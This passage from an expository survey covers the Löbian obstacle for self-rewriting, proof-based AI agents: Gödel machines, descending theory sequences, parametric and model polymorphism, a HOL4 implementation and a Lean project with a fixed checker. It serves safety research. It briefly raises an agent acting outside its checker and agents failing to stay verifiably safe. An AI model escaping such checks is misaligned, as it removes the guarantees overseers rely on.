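Suppose that action a turns the agent into a new suggester-verifier agent with its own theory T′, policy π′ and fallback f′. The policy π′ is what the new agent actually does, and f′ is what it does when no proof passes. Let P′(o′) be the probability that it next observes o′, and EU′ the expected utility from then on. To justify the rewrite, the old agent has to prove three claims in T:

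1. EU(o, a) = P′(∗)·EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′)·EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where the sum runs over all observations o′. The term with the star covers the possibility that something interferes with the machine, so that it no longer works by observing and then acting.
2. If π′ is replaced by f′ in this formula, the result is at least EU(o, f(o)). In other words, the new fallback is no worse than the old one.
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). In other words, the new agent does at least as well as its own fallback.

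The target theorem follows because the new agent is at least as good as the new fallback, which is at least as good as the old one.

The first two claims are about the world, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. The third is what the outsider showed about the original agent. The old agent can prove from the new agent's code that the new agent will either take its default action, in which case the two sides are equal, or take an action for which T′ proves the inequality. To conclude that the inequality is true, the old agent needs the soundness schema for T′. This step is line 4 of A1's argument again, with the default action in place of "no action".

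If T′ is T, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove the required part of the schema only if it already proves that every possible action is at least as good as the new default, which would make that default the worst possible policy. The proof therefore fails when T and T′ are both ZFC, and the agent cannot use it to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a very similar design. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher. The machine's axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current software. When it finds both, the machine runs the new program.

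Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal in a certain sense. If the machine keeps its current software, it continues to search, so the utility of keeping it already includes the value of any better programs the machine would find later. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also proves that switching is better than waiting for an alternative. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but in general they must also be sound, because a consistent theory can prove that a switch is better when it is not.

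He also explains what prevents later changes from being destructive. The machine makes its first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. He therefore thinks later levels of self-improvement need no separate proofs. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that doing so is better according to the current one.

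If the axioms are true, this strong guarantee holds for the changes the machine makes, but it does not ensure that the machine will ever make one. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments the machine could never prove a target theorem, though he gives examples where the proof should be easy. In one, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial software begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that it should stop the set-up and start pressing. In another, the machine makes part of its proof searcher run twice as fast. It may be able to prove that the benefit outweighs the small downside without calculating the utility of either option.

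Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain the same kind of agent, with the same kind of fallback, and so on. They give two reasons why their proof about rewrites fails for such an agent.

The first is the Löbian obstacle. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot show that another Gödel machine with the same theory, which it might rewrite itself into, will accept only good changes.

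The second reason is that the machine has to prove that a change is strictly better than the fallback of staying as it is, but it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so the unchanged machine could then accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore cannot prove that the proposed change is better.

These reasons show only that one particular proof fails, not that a Gödel machine can never rewrite itself. The lever example avoids the second problem, because with every moment of delay the machine loses a reward that it cannot make up later, even by luck. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, which requires only that the change not make things worse. The machine could then justify a faster copy of itself by proving that the copy will do everything the original would have done, only sooner.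 That argument does not require a proof that the theory is consistent.

A participant in *AI reflection problem* argued that in simple cases like the lever, the search for a proof ends, but the machine jumps straight to the best strategy and never upgrades its proof checker. In harder cases, no program may be able to compute the best strategy, or the axioms may be unable to prove that it is the best. The participant found no convincing reason in Schmidhuber's writings why the search should ever end in those cases, and thought Löb's theorem was only one of many possible obstacles. Schmidhuber's theorem therefore protects against bad successors, but it does not show that the machine would produce a long line of good ones.

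### Parents with stronger theories than their successors

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but a stronger theory can still prove that a weaker one is sound. The simplest way around this limit is therefore for each parent agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed this solution, and Fallenstein and Soares applied it to suggester-verifier agents.

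Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, let T2 be T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and so on. If A1 reasons with T1 and A0 reasons with T0, line 3 of A1's argument becomes "if A0 takes action b, then T0 proves b → G". Line 4 becomes "if T0 proves b → G, then b → G", which is now an axiom of T1. The rest of the argument still holds.

The drawback is that the theories run out. An agent that starts with T7 can build a successor that uses T6, which can build one that uses T5, and so on down to T0, for a total of seven rewrites. The agent that uses T0 can still act on its proofs, but it cannot use this argument to approve another successor. Each generation also has fewer axioms than its parent, although self-improvement was meant to produce agents that reason better.

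The designers have to trust the strongest theory in the sequence, because the line of agents starts with it. This takes more than trust in ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares derive the consistency of all these theories from ZFC plus the axiom that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

Arguably, the designers should accept the stronger theories anyway. Halbach discusses the thesis that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to accepting that it is sound. On this view, designers who accept T0 must also accept T1, and therefore T2, and so on. The agents go through the same sequence in the opposite direction, from stronger theories to weaker ones. Alan Turing studied sequences of theories that grow in this way in 1939.

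Halbach points out that the commitment can lead to contradiction. PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but it becomes inconsistent when we add the statement that it is consistent. He also notes that soundness proofs are not trivial, and that people have made bad mistakes even when formulating systems of logic. The outsider's assumption that T is sound is therefore substantial, and the safety of the whole line depends on it.

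Designers can start with a theory above every Tn, but the line of successors can still make only finitely many rewrites. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with infinite ordinals. The first, ω (omega), comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Let Tω contain all the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. An agent with Tω can prove the soundness of any Tn in the sequence, so it can build a successor that uses T1,000 or T1,000,000. But it has to pick a finite n, and after that, the line has at most n rewrites left. If the agent starts with Tω+1, it can first build a successor with Tω, which can wait to choose n until it knows more about how many rewrites it will need.

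Higher ordinals let the agents put off the choice more often, but not forever. Every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and an endless descent would have none, so every descent is finite, even if nobody can set a limit on its length in advance. An endless line of agents needs theories that do not get weaker from parent to successor. Logicians have found sequences of sound theories with this property for certain kinds of statement.

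## Sequences of theories that allow unlimited self-modification

A line of agents that starts with T7 runs out of theories because it counts down to T0. Marcello Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories, T-0, T-1, T-2 and so on, in which each theory proves the next one sound. The 2013 paper on tiling agents presents this sequence along with a repair by Benja Fallenstein, in which the parent and its successor use exactly the same theory. Neither repair contradicts Löb's theorem. In both, only an outsider can complete the induction that covers the whole line of agents, and the agents themselves prove something weaker.

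### Why the simplest endless descent fails

Suppose that, for every n, T-n is PA plus the soundness schema for T-(n+1). An agent that uses T-0 could then approve a successor that uses T-1, which could approve one that uses T-2, and so on. At each step, line 4 of the parent's argument would be an axiom.

This definition has no starting point, because the axioms of T-0 mention proofs in T-1, whose axioms mention proofs in T-2, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof, mainly by Will Sawin, that such a definition still determines what every theory in the sequence proves. Suppose every theory proves every sentence. Then, for any φ, PA can confirm that T-(n+1) proves φ, and T-n has the axiom "if T-(n+1) proves φ, then φ", so T-n proves φ too. This solution fits the definition, and it is the only one, so every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

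A more general theorem explains what went wrong. The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could list an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit the answer to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. A computer can list such a sequence, and its theories can all be sound. But the theories cannot all be consistent if PA proves the general statement "for every n, theory n proves that theory n+1 is consistent".

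To see why, suppose that PA does prove this general statement, and that all the theories contain PA. Let C be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent". Someone who reasons in PA plus C can argue as follows:

1. By C, some theory in the sequence is consistent. Call it theory n.
2. Theory n proves that theory n+1 is consistent, so it proves C.
3. Theory n also contains PA, so it proves everything that PA plus C proves.
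4. Since theory n is consistent, PA plus C is consistent too.

PA plus C proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore proves that C is false, and every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

For the simple sequence, PA can prove directly from the definition that every theory proves the next one consistent. In a sequence that works, each theory must still prove the next one consistent, but PA must be able to prove this for each particular n without being able to prove it for all n.

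### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff separated them by adding a condition that has nothing to do with agents. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. T-n is now PA plus, for each φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → (if T-(n+1) proves φ, then φ).

Assume that ZF is consistent. For any particular n, such as 1,000, PA can prove ψ(n) by decoding n and checking that it is not a proof of a contradiction. T-1,000 therefore proves the whole soundness schema for T-1,001, so an agent with T-1,000 can approve a successor with T-1,001. The same holds for every other n. But PA cannot prove "for all n, ψ(n)", because that sentence expresses the consistency of ZF, so the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay does not apply.

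To prove that these theories are consistent, we first suppose, working inside ZF, that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Since ψ(n) is false, the extra axioms of T-n have no effect, and T-n proves exactly what PA proves. The condition holds for every smaller number, so T-(n−1) amounts to PA plus the soundness schema for PA, T-(n−2) amounts to PA plus the soundness schema for T-(n−1), and so on down to T-0. This is the finite sequence from the previous section, and ZF proves that all of its members are consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T-0 is consistent", or equivalently "if T-0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

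We now reason outside ZF. Suppose T-0 is inconsistent. A derivation of a contradiction can be checked line by line, so ZF would prove that T-0 is inconsistent, and from that it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T-0 is too. Induction on n extends this to every T-n. If T-(n+1) were inconsistent, T-n would prove that it is, but T-n also proves that T-(n+1) is consistent, so T-n would be inconsistent as well. Łełyk and Walsh use a very similar construction by the logician Albert Visser.

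The drawback is that T-0 proves a false statement, namely that ZF is inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem. Let E be the sentence "every T-n proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves E. Each T-n contains PA, so it proves that T-(n+1) proves that ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) holds, the extra axiom of T-n then implies that ZF is inconsistent. If ψ(n) fails, n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is again inconsistent. Every T-n can prove this by combining the two cases, so E holds if PA proves E. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if E is provable, then E", and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

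An outsider can no longer argue for the agents' safety by assuming that whatever their theories prove is true. For some goals, though, the theories only need to be consistent. Suppose the goal is for a safe to stay shut at every time t, in a world that a computer could simulate, and T-n proves "if I take action b, the safe stays shut at every time t". If this were false, the safe would be open at some particular time, and PA could prove that by calculating what happens up to then. T-n would then prove both the statement and its negation, making it inconsistent. So if T-n is consistent, the statement is true, even though T-n also has false theorems, and the outsider's induction over the line of agents still works for this goal.

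The safety argument does not work for a goal such as "the safe will be open at some time". No calculation up to a fixed time can refute this statement, so a consistent theory may prove it even when it is false. An agent that uses the T-n theories can fall into the procrastination paradox in this way.

### One theory for every generation

Fallenstein's repair, parametric polymorphism, keeps the theory the same and reduces what each agent has to prove about its successor. The theory is called Tκ. Its language has an extra symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for some natural number that the theory does not specify. Its axioms are those of PA plus, for each statement φ(κ),

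if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Tκ refers to its own proofs, which Gödel's coding allows. The axiom is weaker than the soundness schema because a proof of φ(κ) yields only φ(κ − 1).

An outsider can prove by induction that all the axioms of Tκ are true whichever number κ stands for:

- Base case: let κ be 0. Every new axiom begins "if κ > 0", so each is trivially true.
- Inductive step: suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything that Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, and φ(n) is just φ(κ − 1). So the new axioms are true when κ is n + 1.

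Tκ is therefore consistent. It can prove "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent", but it cannot prove that κ > 0, because that is false when κ is 0. So it never proves its own consistency outright, and Gödel's theorem is satisfied.

Each agent now takes an action only if it has a proof in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps, meaning that nothing unsafe happens during the next κ steps. Without such a proof it does nothing, and we can assume, as with the shut safe, that doing nothing is safe. A parent that wants to build a successor of the same kind can argue in Tκ:

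1. Building the successor takes one step, and nothing unsafe happens in that step.
2. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
3. If κ > 0, the successor will either do nothing, which is safe, or take an action that Tκ proves to be safe for κ steps.
4. By the new axiom, that action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
5. One safe step followed by κ − 1 safe steps makes κ safe steps.

This completes the parent's proof. The parent relied on the successor's proof for only κ − 1 steps, which was enough because one of the κ steps had already passed. The successor and every later agent can use the same argument to approve their own successors.

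The parent has proved only that the line is safe for κ steps, and Tκ does not fix the value of κ. The outsider, who knows that the axioms are true for every value of κ, can take κ to be any number and conclude that the line is safe for every number of steps. To reach the same conclusion, an agent would have to show that its own axioms are true for every κ. That would amount to proving its own theory sound, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

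### Sound theories, and how much trust they can pass on

Herreshoff's theories are endless but unsound. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence without this fault, which came out of work with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Call these theories U0, U1, U2 and so on. Un is PA plus the single axiom

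ψ(n) → Un+1 is consistent,

where ψ(n) now refers to contradictions in ZFC. The sequence is a "consistency waterfall", whereas researchers call Herreshoff's sequence, which passes on soundness, "Marcello's waterfall".

For each particular n, PA proves ψ(n) by checking, so Un proves that Un+1 is consistent. As before, the argument about the first number that encodes a contradiction shows that all the theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are then also sound, because the only axiom of Un that PA lacks is "if ψ(n) holds, then Un+1 is consistent", which is true because Un+1 is consistent.

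Un proves that Un+1 is consistent, which is enough to give the parent line 4 for every statement of the form "for all l, a checkable property holds of l". If such a statement is false, it fails for some particular l, and Un+1 can prove that by calculation. Un+1 would then be inconsistent if it also proved the statement, and Un proves that Un+1 is consistent. So Un proves "if Un+1 proves this statement, then the statement is true". "Up to time l, the AI has not destroyed the world" is a checkable property if the world is computable, so an agent with Un can approve a successor with Un+1 when its goal is never to destroy the world. Fallenstein and Soares note that the agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites because the indices go up, and they extend the method to agents that maximise discounted utility.

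Each theory is weaker than the one before it, since Un proves that Un+1 is consistent and Un+1 cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians usually measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal. The ordinals of U0, U1, U2 and so on never rise, and ordinals cannot fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that all of them have the ordinal of PA, but did not have time to check. ZFC is not essential. The condition can refer to contradictions in U0 itself, and the outsider then needs to believe only that PA is consistent, that PA plus that statement is consistent, and so on.

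PA cannot prove that every Un proves the next theory consistent. An agent with U0 can see that its successor will be able to approve another successor, because checking one more number is easy. But it cannot prove in PA that this goes on forever. Proving that requires assuming that ZFC is consistent, or something similar.

A natural next step is to look for sound theories that pass on more than this. The limit depends on how many times a statement switches between "for every" and "there is". Consider three goals:

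- The safe is shut at every time. This says "for every time", followed by something a computer can check.
- Every request eventually gets an answer. This says "for every request there is a time".
- The error in some estimate shrinks to zero. This says "for every tolerance there is a time such that, at every later time", the error is within the tolerance.

A computer can list an endless sequence of theories that are reliable about statements like the second, in which each theory proves that the next is reliable about them, but no computer can list such a sequence for statements like the third. Both results come from earlier work by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh, which Łełyk and Walsh describe in terms of "1-consistency" and "2-consistency".

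So the false theorem in T-0 was not due only to the choice of ψ. Each T-n proves the next theory sound for statements of every form, including the third. If one theory in the sequence were reliable about statements of the third form, its conclusion that the next theory is sound would be true, and the same would hold for every later theory. The rest of the sequence would then contradict the theorem. No computable sequence of theories can remain sound if each theory proves the next one fully sound.

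A parent that picks its successor's theory in response to unpredictable events might follow a sequence that no computer could have listed. Łełyk and Walsh studied sequences of this kind in 2025 and found that the result depends on how the theories refer to one another. If each theory has to make its claim about a specific program that lists the next theory's axioms, then a wide class of uncomputable sequences also fails, under a technical condition. This is the natural reading for an agent that writes its successor's code. If each theory can instead pick out the next theory's axioms with a more complicated formula, some uncomputable sequences do pass on the stronger kind of trust. A parent would have little use for these sequences, because it could not in general compute its successor's axioms.

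### An implementation in a theorem prover

All these results are pencil-and-paper mathematics. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a relative of parametric polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), hardly anyone had tried to model verification systems inside themselves, and researchers working only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay.

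The work involves outer HOL, the logic that HOL4 uses, and inner HOL, a description of that logic written in outer HOL. Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in every model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code, with some 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, to build a particular model in which the inner version of a statement means the same as the outer version. So if φ is provable in inner HOL, then φ holds in outer HOL.

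HOL cannot prove itself consistent, so this requires outer HOL to assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Proofs in inner HOL may not use that assumption. One such step would let a parent approve a successor, but the successor could not approve another in the same way. Adding the assumption to φ does not help, because the software then requires a type that is smaller than itself. MIRI reports that the most important difficulties not apparent from the theory came from HOL's type variables.

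The solution is to count. Let L(t) say roughly that t inaccessible cardinals exist, one inside another. The running example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version, including a new mechanism for accepting updates. Safe(t, v) says that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of

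for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves in outer HOL that, if such a proof exists, then for every t, L(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). Trusting the inner proof raises the counter in L by one.

Suppose people have checked that the first version, v0, behaves safely until an update arrives. Assume L(t + 1). Every v that v0 installs comes with the required proof, so Safe(t, v) holds. The update to v counts as one more, so Safe(t + 1, v0) holds. This shows that L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v0), with the same number on both sides. Together with the check of v0, this is the same sentence that v0 requires of its successors. The extra cardinal allows for the extra update, and the argument also works inside inner HOL, so a later version can use it too. The technique is called model polymorphism because the proof uses a slightly different model for each t.

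As with Tκ, the agents prove safety only on a condition that depends on t. To conclude that the system is safe for every t, an outsider has to assume L(t) for every t. One way to justify this is to add to ZFC the axiom that a Mahlo cardinal exists. Set theorists often assume this, but it is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible cardinal, and it is a lot to assume for one file.

When the foundation Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, it sent the paper to an outside expert and two of its own advisers. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the expert wrote that, as far as they knew, the paper was the first to demonstrate a general-purpose mechanised logic that supports towers of such reasoning of any depth. The expert estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to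 start such a project. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not built the operating system or any other self-updating program, and the expert could find no executable checker for the inner proofs, which a self-updating program would need. The approach might therefore fail at scale in ways nobody could yet predict.

Both internal reviewers doubted that the obstacle would matter for real AI systems, which they expected to reason by heuristics or with probabilities. One of them also suggested easier solutions. Designers could add soundness axioms up to some large finite depth, or build the agent from modules and let it improve some of them as long as those modules kept certain weak properties.

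Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that a case study was missing and reported that the follow-on project was slow because HOL needed work. MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found it did not help. A large finite depth did help "in a sense", and Soares could have picked a big number if his goal had been to build an agent out of arithmetic. But he saw the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning, and thought that removing it would teach researchers little about the gap.

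The reviewer seems right on the practical point. Designers who only wanted a proof-based agent to rewrite itself a billion times could start it with T1,000,000,000, which requires weaker assumptions than a Mahlo cardinal. The endless constructions are worth their drawbacks only to someone who wants to know how an agent could trust its own way of reasoning without limiting how many times it can rewrite itself. Soares said that this was the aim, not building practical AI systems out of theorem provers.

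The theorem prover Milawa already replaces its own proof checker. Fallenstein and Kumar explain that it accepts a new checker if it has a proof that every sentence provable with the new checker was provable with the old one. Like the rule "cannot lose in fewer steps", this test only compares the successor with the parent. It allows checkers that are faster and more convenient, but never one that proves anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a version of HOL that would require a proof of soundness instead, which could allow the checker to grow stronger.

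### Weaker arithmetic and weaker introspection

Löb's theorem fails for any theory that breaks one of its assumptions. The logician Dan Willard has weakened arithmetic, and some of the resulting theories prove their own consistency, which no consistent theory that contains PA can do. In one family, any two numbers have a sum, but the theory cannot prove that any two numbers have a product, and the consistency it proves covers only tableau proofs, a restricted kind of proof that cannot build on lemmas. Another family proves its consistency for ordinary proofs but has no axiom saying that every number has a successor. Despite these limits, some of the theories prove a version of every PA theorem of the form "for all l, a checkable property holds".

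An agent could keep such a theory from one generation to the next. But a parent can derive line 4 from a proof of consistency only if it can also show that its successor would discover any false claim by calculation. Fallenstein's theories get this from PA, which can turn any finished calculation into a proof. A theory that cannot prove that products exist cannot do this in general, so its proof of its own consistency may not help the agent approve anything.

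*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) weakens the agent's knowledge of itself. It interprets □φ as "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ" instead of "T proves φ". The proof of Löb's theorem still works if the agent can form self-referential sentences like L and facts (a), (b) and (c) hold under the new interpretation. Fact (c) then becomes "if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it".

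The standard logic of knowledge, S5, implies all three facts and also that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach shows that if we allow self-referential sentences, an S5 agent knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief, KD45, also becomes contradictory, because it assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent. He argues that logicians cannot just forbid self-reference, because people understand sentences like "I do not believe this sentence", and so would an advanced artificial agent.

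Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics of knowledge and belief. He keeps the principle that knowledge is true and treats (a) and (b) as fixed features of this kind of logic, so he gives up (c). An agent can then know something without knowing that it knows it. This is plausible for people, who often fail to notice what they know. It does not help an agent that acts on proofs in a theory like PA, because (c) holds of provability in such a theory. To drop (c), the designers would have to build an agent whose knowledge was something other than what it can prove.

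### What the constructions leave unsolved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered their repairs as existence proofs, which show that an endless line of proof-using agents is possible but are not plausible designs for a mind. In Herreshoff's sequence, for example, the thousandth-generation agent can trust its successor only after checking that the number 1,000 does not encode a contradiction in set theory, which has no bearing on whether the successor is trustworthy. Łełyk and Walsh remark that the known endless sequences generally rely on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that building one from natural theories may be impossible.

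After a MIRI workshop, Abram Demski collected more specific complaints in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, crediting the ideas to the participants and to earlier work. The consistency waterfall and model polymorphism had already solved the two standard test problems, the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The participants were still dissatisfied, so they looked for harder tests.

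One is the imitation problem, which arises when an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computing and sees that an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, has already chosen action a. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe. Taking a as well would save time, but the agent cannot justify it. An agent that uses a waterfall trusts only theories further down the sequence than its own, and the copy uses the same theory as the agent, so the agent cannot trust the copy's proof. With model polymorphism, the agent can conclude from the copy's proof that a is safe for κ steps only that a is safe for κ − 1 steps. That is enough to trust a decision made one step later, but the current decision requires safety for κ steps.

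A commenter argued that an agent ought to fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action a. The agent knows that it takes only actions it has proved safe, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it, even though a could be any action and nobody has checked it. Demski responded by adding a condition that the copy must have made its decision by itself, or at least that a chain of imitators must end with an agent that worked out the decision itself.

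The notebook problem is about trusting one's past self. An agent that is short of memory proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can work out that it must have proved φ, so it knows □φ (that φ is provable). But by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer φ from □φ, so it would have to prove the theorem again.

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act on □φ, or on □□φ, just as it would act on φ, without inferring φ itself. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem, because the agent may be able to prove that its copy proved φ with some number of boxes in front, without being able to prove how many. The proposal does not remove the original obstacle either.

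The last test is called the AI suicide problem. An agent with a strict safety requirement may be unable to prove that its own future actions will be safe. It can prove that a switched-off machine will do nothing, so it switches itself off. An agent that uses a waterfall can avoid this by turning itself into a successor with the next theory, which it does trust. But it then has to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code, even if there is nothing to improve. Model polymorphism passes this test because the agent can approve leaving its code unchanged. Yudkowsky objected that it passes only on a technicality, because the agent still wants its future self to differ from its present self, and the passage of time happens to make the one change it wants.

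## Keeping one part of the agent fixed

The endless constructions were meant for an agent that may rewrite anything, including the part that judges rewrites. Designers can avoid most of the difficulty by preventing the agent from changing that part.

Suppose a fixed checker controls an agent's motors and allows an action only if there is a proof in T that the action keeps the safe shut. The agent can rewrite everything except the checker, so every version it can turn into acts through the same checker. An outsider who believes that T is sound can conclude that the safe stays shut whichever versions the agent chooses, without any version having to prove anything about the next.

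The program that accepted only exact copies of itself was just as easy to verify, but it could not improve. With only one part fixed, the agent can replace its whole method of finding actions and proofs.

### A theory that grows under a fixed checker

The small software project *climber* (Reservoir, 2026), released in June, applies this idea to logical theories. Its page on Reservoir, the package index for the proof language Lean, describes a theory that may adopt any new axioms that come with a proof of their truth. Lean's kernel, the program that checks every proof, never changes.

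The base theory, B, deals with sentences built from letters such as p and q, a symbol for falsehood, and "if … then". It has three axiom schemas, which are patterns for axioms, and one rule, which derives q from p and p → q. An extension consists of a new schema and a certificate, which is a Lean proof that every sentence fitting the schema is true. If the kernel accepts the certificate, the schema is added to the theory.

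The project's main theorem is that every theory that can be built in this way proves only true sentences. The proof is by induction on the lines of a derivation. Each line is an axiom of B, which is true; an instance of an admitted schema, which is true by its certificate; or a consequence of earlier lines by the rule, which preserves truth.

"Proves only true sentences" is therefore an inductive invariant, and it holds however the extensions are chosen. Here the language model Claude chooses them, and nobody has to predict its proposals or trust its judgement. Claude proposes a schema with a certificate, and if Lean rejects the proposal, Claude sees the error message and gets one more try.

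One possible extension is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true in ordinary logic but cannot be proved in B. The project shows this by giving each sentence a value of 0, ½ or 1. Falsehood gets 0. A sentence a → b gets 1 if the value of a is no greater than the value of b, and otherwise gets the value of b. B's axioms always get 1, and its inference rule preserves this, so everything B proves gets 1. But Peirce's law gets ½ when p is ½ and q is 0.

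Another extension is the soundness schema for B, "if B proves φ, then φ", whose certificate is a Lean proof that B is sound. The enlarged theory proves that B is consistent. Here the theory can get stronger at each step, whereas the agents that started with T7 had to move to weaker theories. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the certificates come from Lean, whose logic is much stronger than B's. But Lean cannot prove its own logic sound, so no certificate could admit an axiom that requires such a proof.

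The project is small, and Reservoir calls it a "one-rung skeleton". B contains no arithmetic and has no axioms about provability, so showing that it cannot prove its own consistency is much easier than proving Gödel's theorem. A typical run admits Peirce's law or one of two other laws of classical logic. Given B, each of the three implies the others, so admitting a second or third adds nothing. The bigger limitation is that climber produces theories, which cannot act. An agent that can act might find a way to do so without going through the kernel.

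### A second agent that thinks but does not act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, proposed a restriction that would keep an agent's successor closer to the climber's position. He began with a machine M that may take a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in M's theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Like the agent with the notebook, M now knows that A is provable but cannot in general infer A without going through the proof.

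Letting M act on "A is provable" as it would act on A solves this problem, but Weaver found this rule too narrow. M might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. The rule would then not permit M to act, although proving either half would have been enough.

Weaver therefore added a predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. In the enlarged theory, A implies "A is assertible", and the theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It has no general axiom that "A is assertible" implies A, because such an axiom would bring back the contradiction. Instead, M may act on "A is assertible" exactly as it would act on A. Weaver showed that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. Consistency alone is not enough, since the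 enlarged theory that starts from PA plus "PA is inconsistent" proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

This lets M use an assistant's results, but it does not let M hand over control. If the assistant acts for itself, M has to approve in advance every judgement the assistant might make. Weaver would let the assistant think but not act, so that M deals with one reported sentence at a time, which the new rule can handle. He suggested that for a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may change. For example, it might be allowed to improve its search for proofs but not to change the code that permits actions.

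Weaver also gave what he called a nonstandard solution for successors that do act. All the agents share one theory, but each needs a proof that its action makes it "assertible that it is assertible that …" the goal is met. The first agent's proof needs κ₁ repetitions of "assertible", the second's needs κ₂, and so on. Each κ is one more than the next (κ₁ = κ₂ + 1), so the sequence falls forever. No sequence of ordinary natural numbers can do that, but the theory is still consistent because any one proof uses only finitely many of these equations. Weaver doubted that the problem of delegating action, as posed, had any standard solution.

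### Separate tests for internal and external actions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in their 2013 paper on tiling agents, wrote the distinction between thinking and acting into the acceptance rule itself. Let G again be the goal that the safe stays shut. The agent takes an action a only if T proves ψ(a), which combines two conditions:

- If a is external, then taking a achieves G.
- If a is internal, then after a the agent will take an action a′ only if T proves ψ(a′).

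Suppose a parent could rewrite itself into a successor that follows the same rule. Because the rewrite is internal, the parent only has to prove that the successor will act on proofs of ψ, which it can read from the successor's code. This is line 3 of A1's argument. The parent doesn't need line 4, the step from "T proves it" to "it is true", so it doesn't need the soundness schema.

The outsider supplies that step. If T is sound, every action the first version takes satisfies ψ, so its external actions keep the safe shut and its internal actions lead only to versions that also act on proofs of ψ. By induction, the same is true of every later version.

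The rule works only because the external test does not refer to proofs. Suppose instead that an action were acceptable if it was safe or if T proved it acceptable. For every action, T would then prove that if T proves the action acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T would prove that every action is acceptable, including opening the safe.

Letting an action pass if it met either test would be just as bad. Opening the safe would pass the internal test, which requires only that the agent still act only on proofs afterwards, because opening the safe does not alter the agent's code. The guarantee therefore depends on correctly classifying every action as internal or external.

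### Where the agent ends

Under the split rule, running a new program on a second machine is an external action, so the parent would have to prove outright that the new program keeps the safe shut. This brings back the Löbian obstacle. The parent can therefore turn itself into the new program, but it cannot use the same argument to justify running that program on a second machine.

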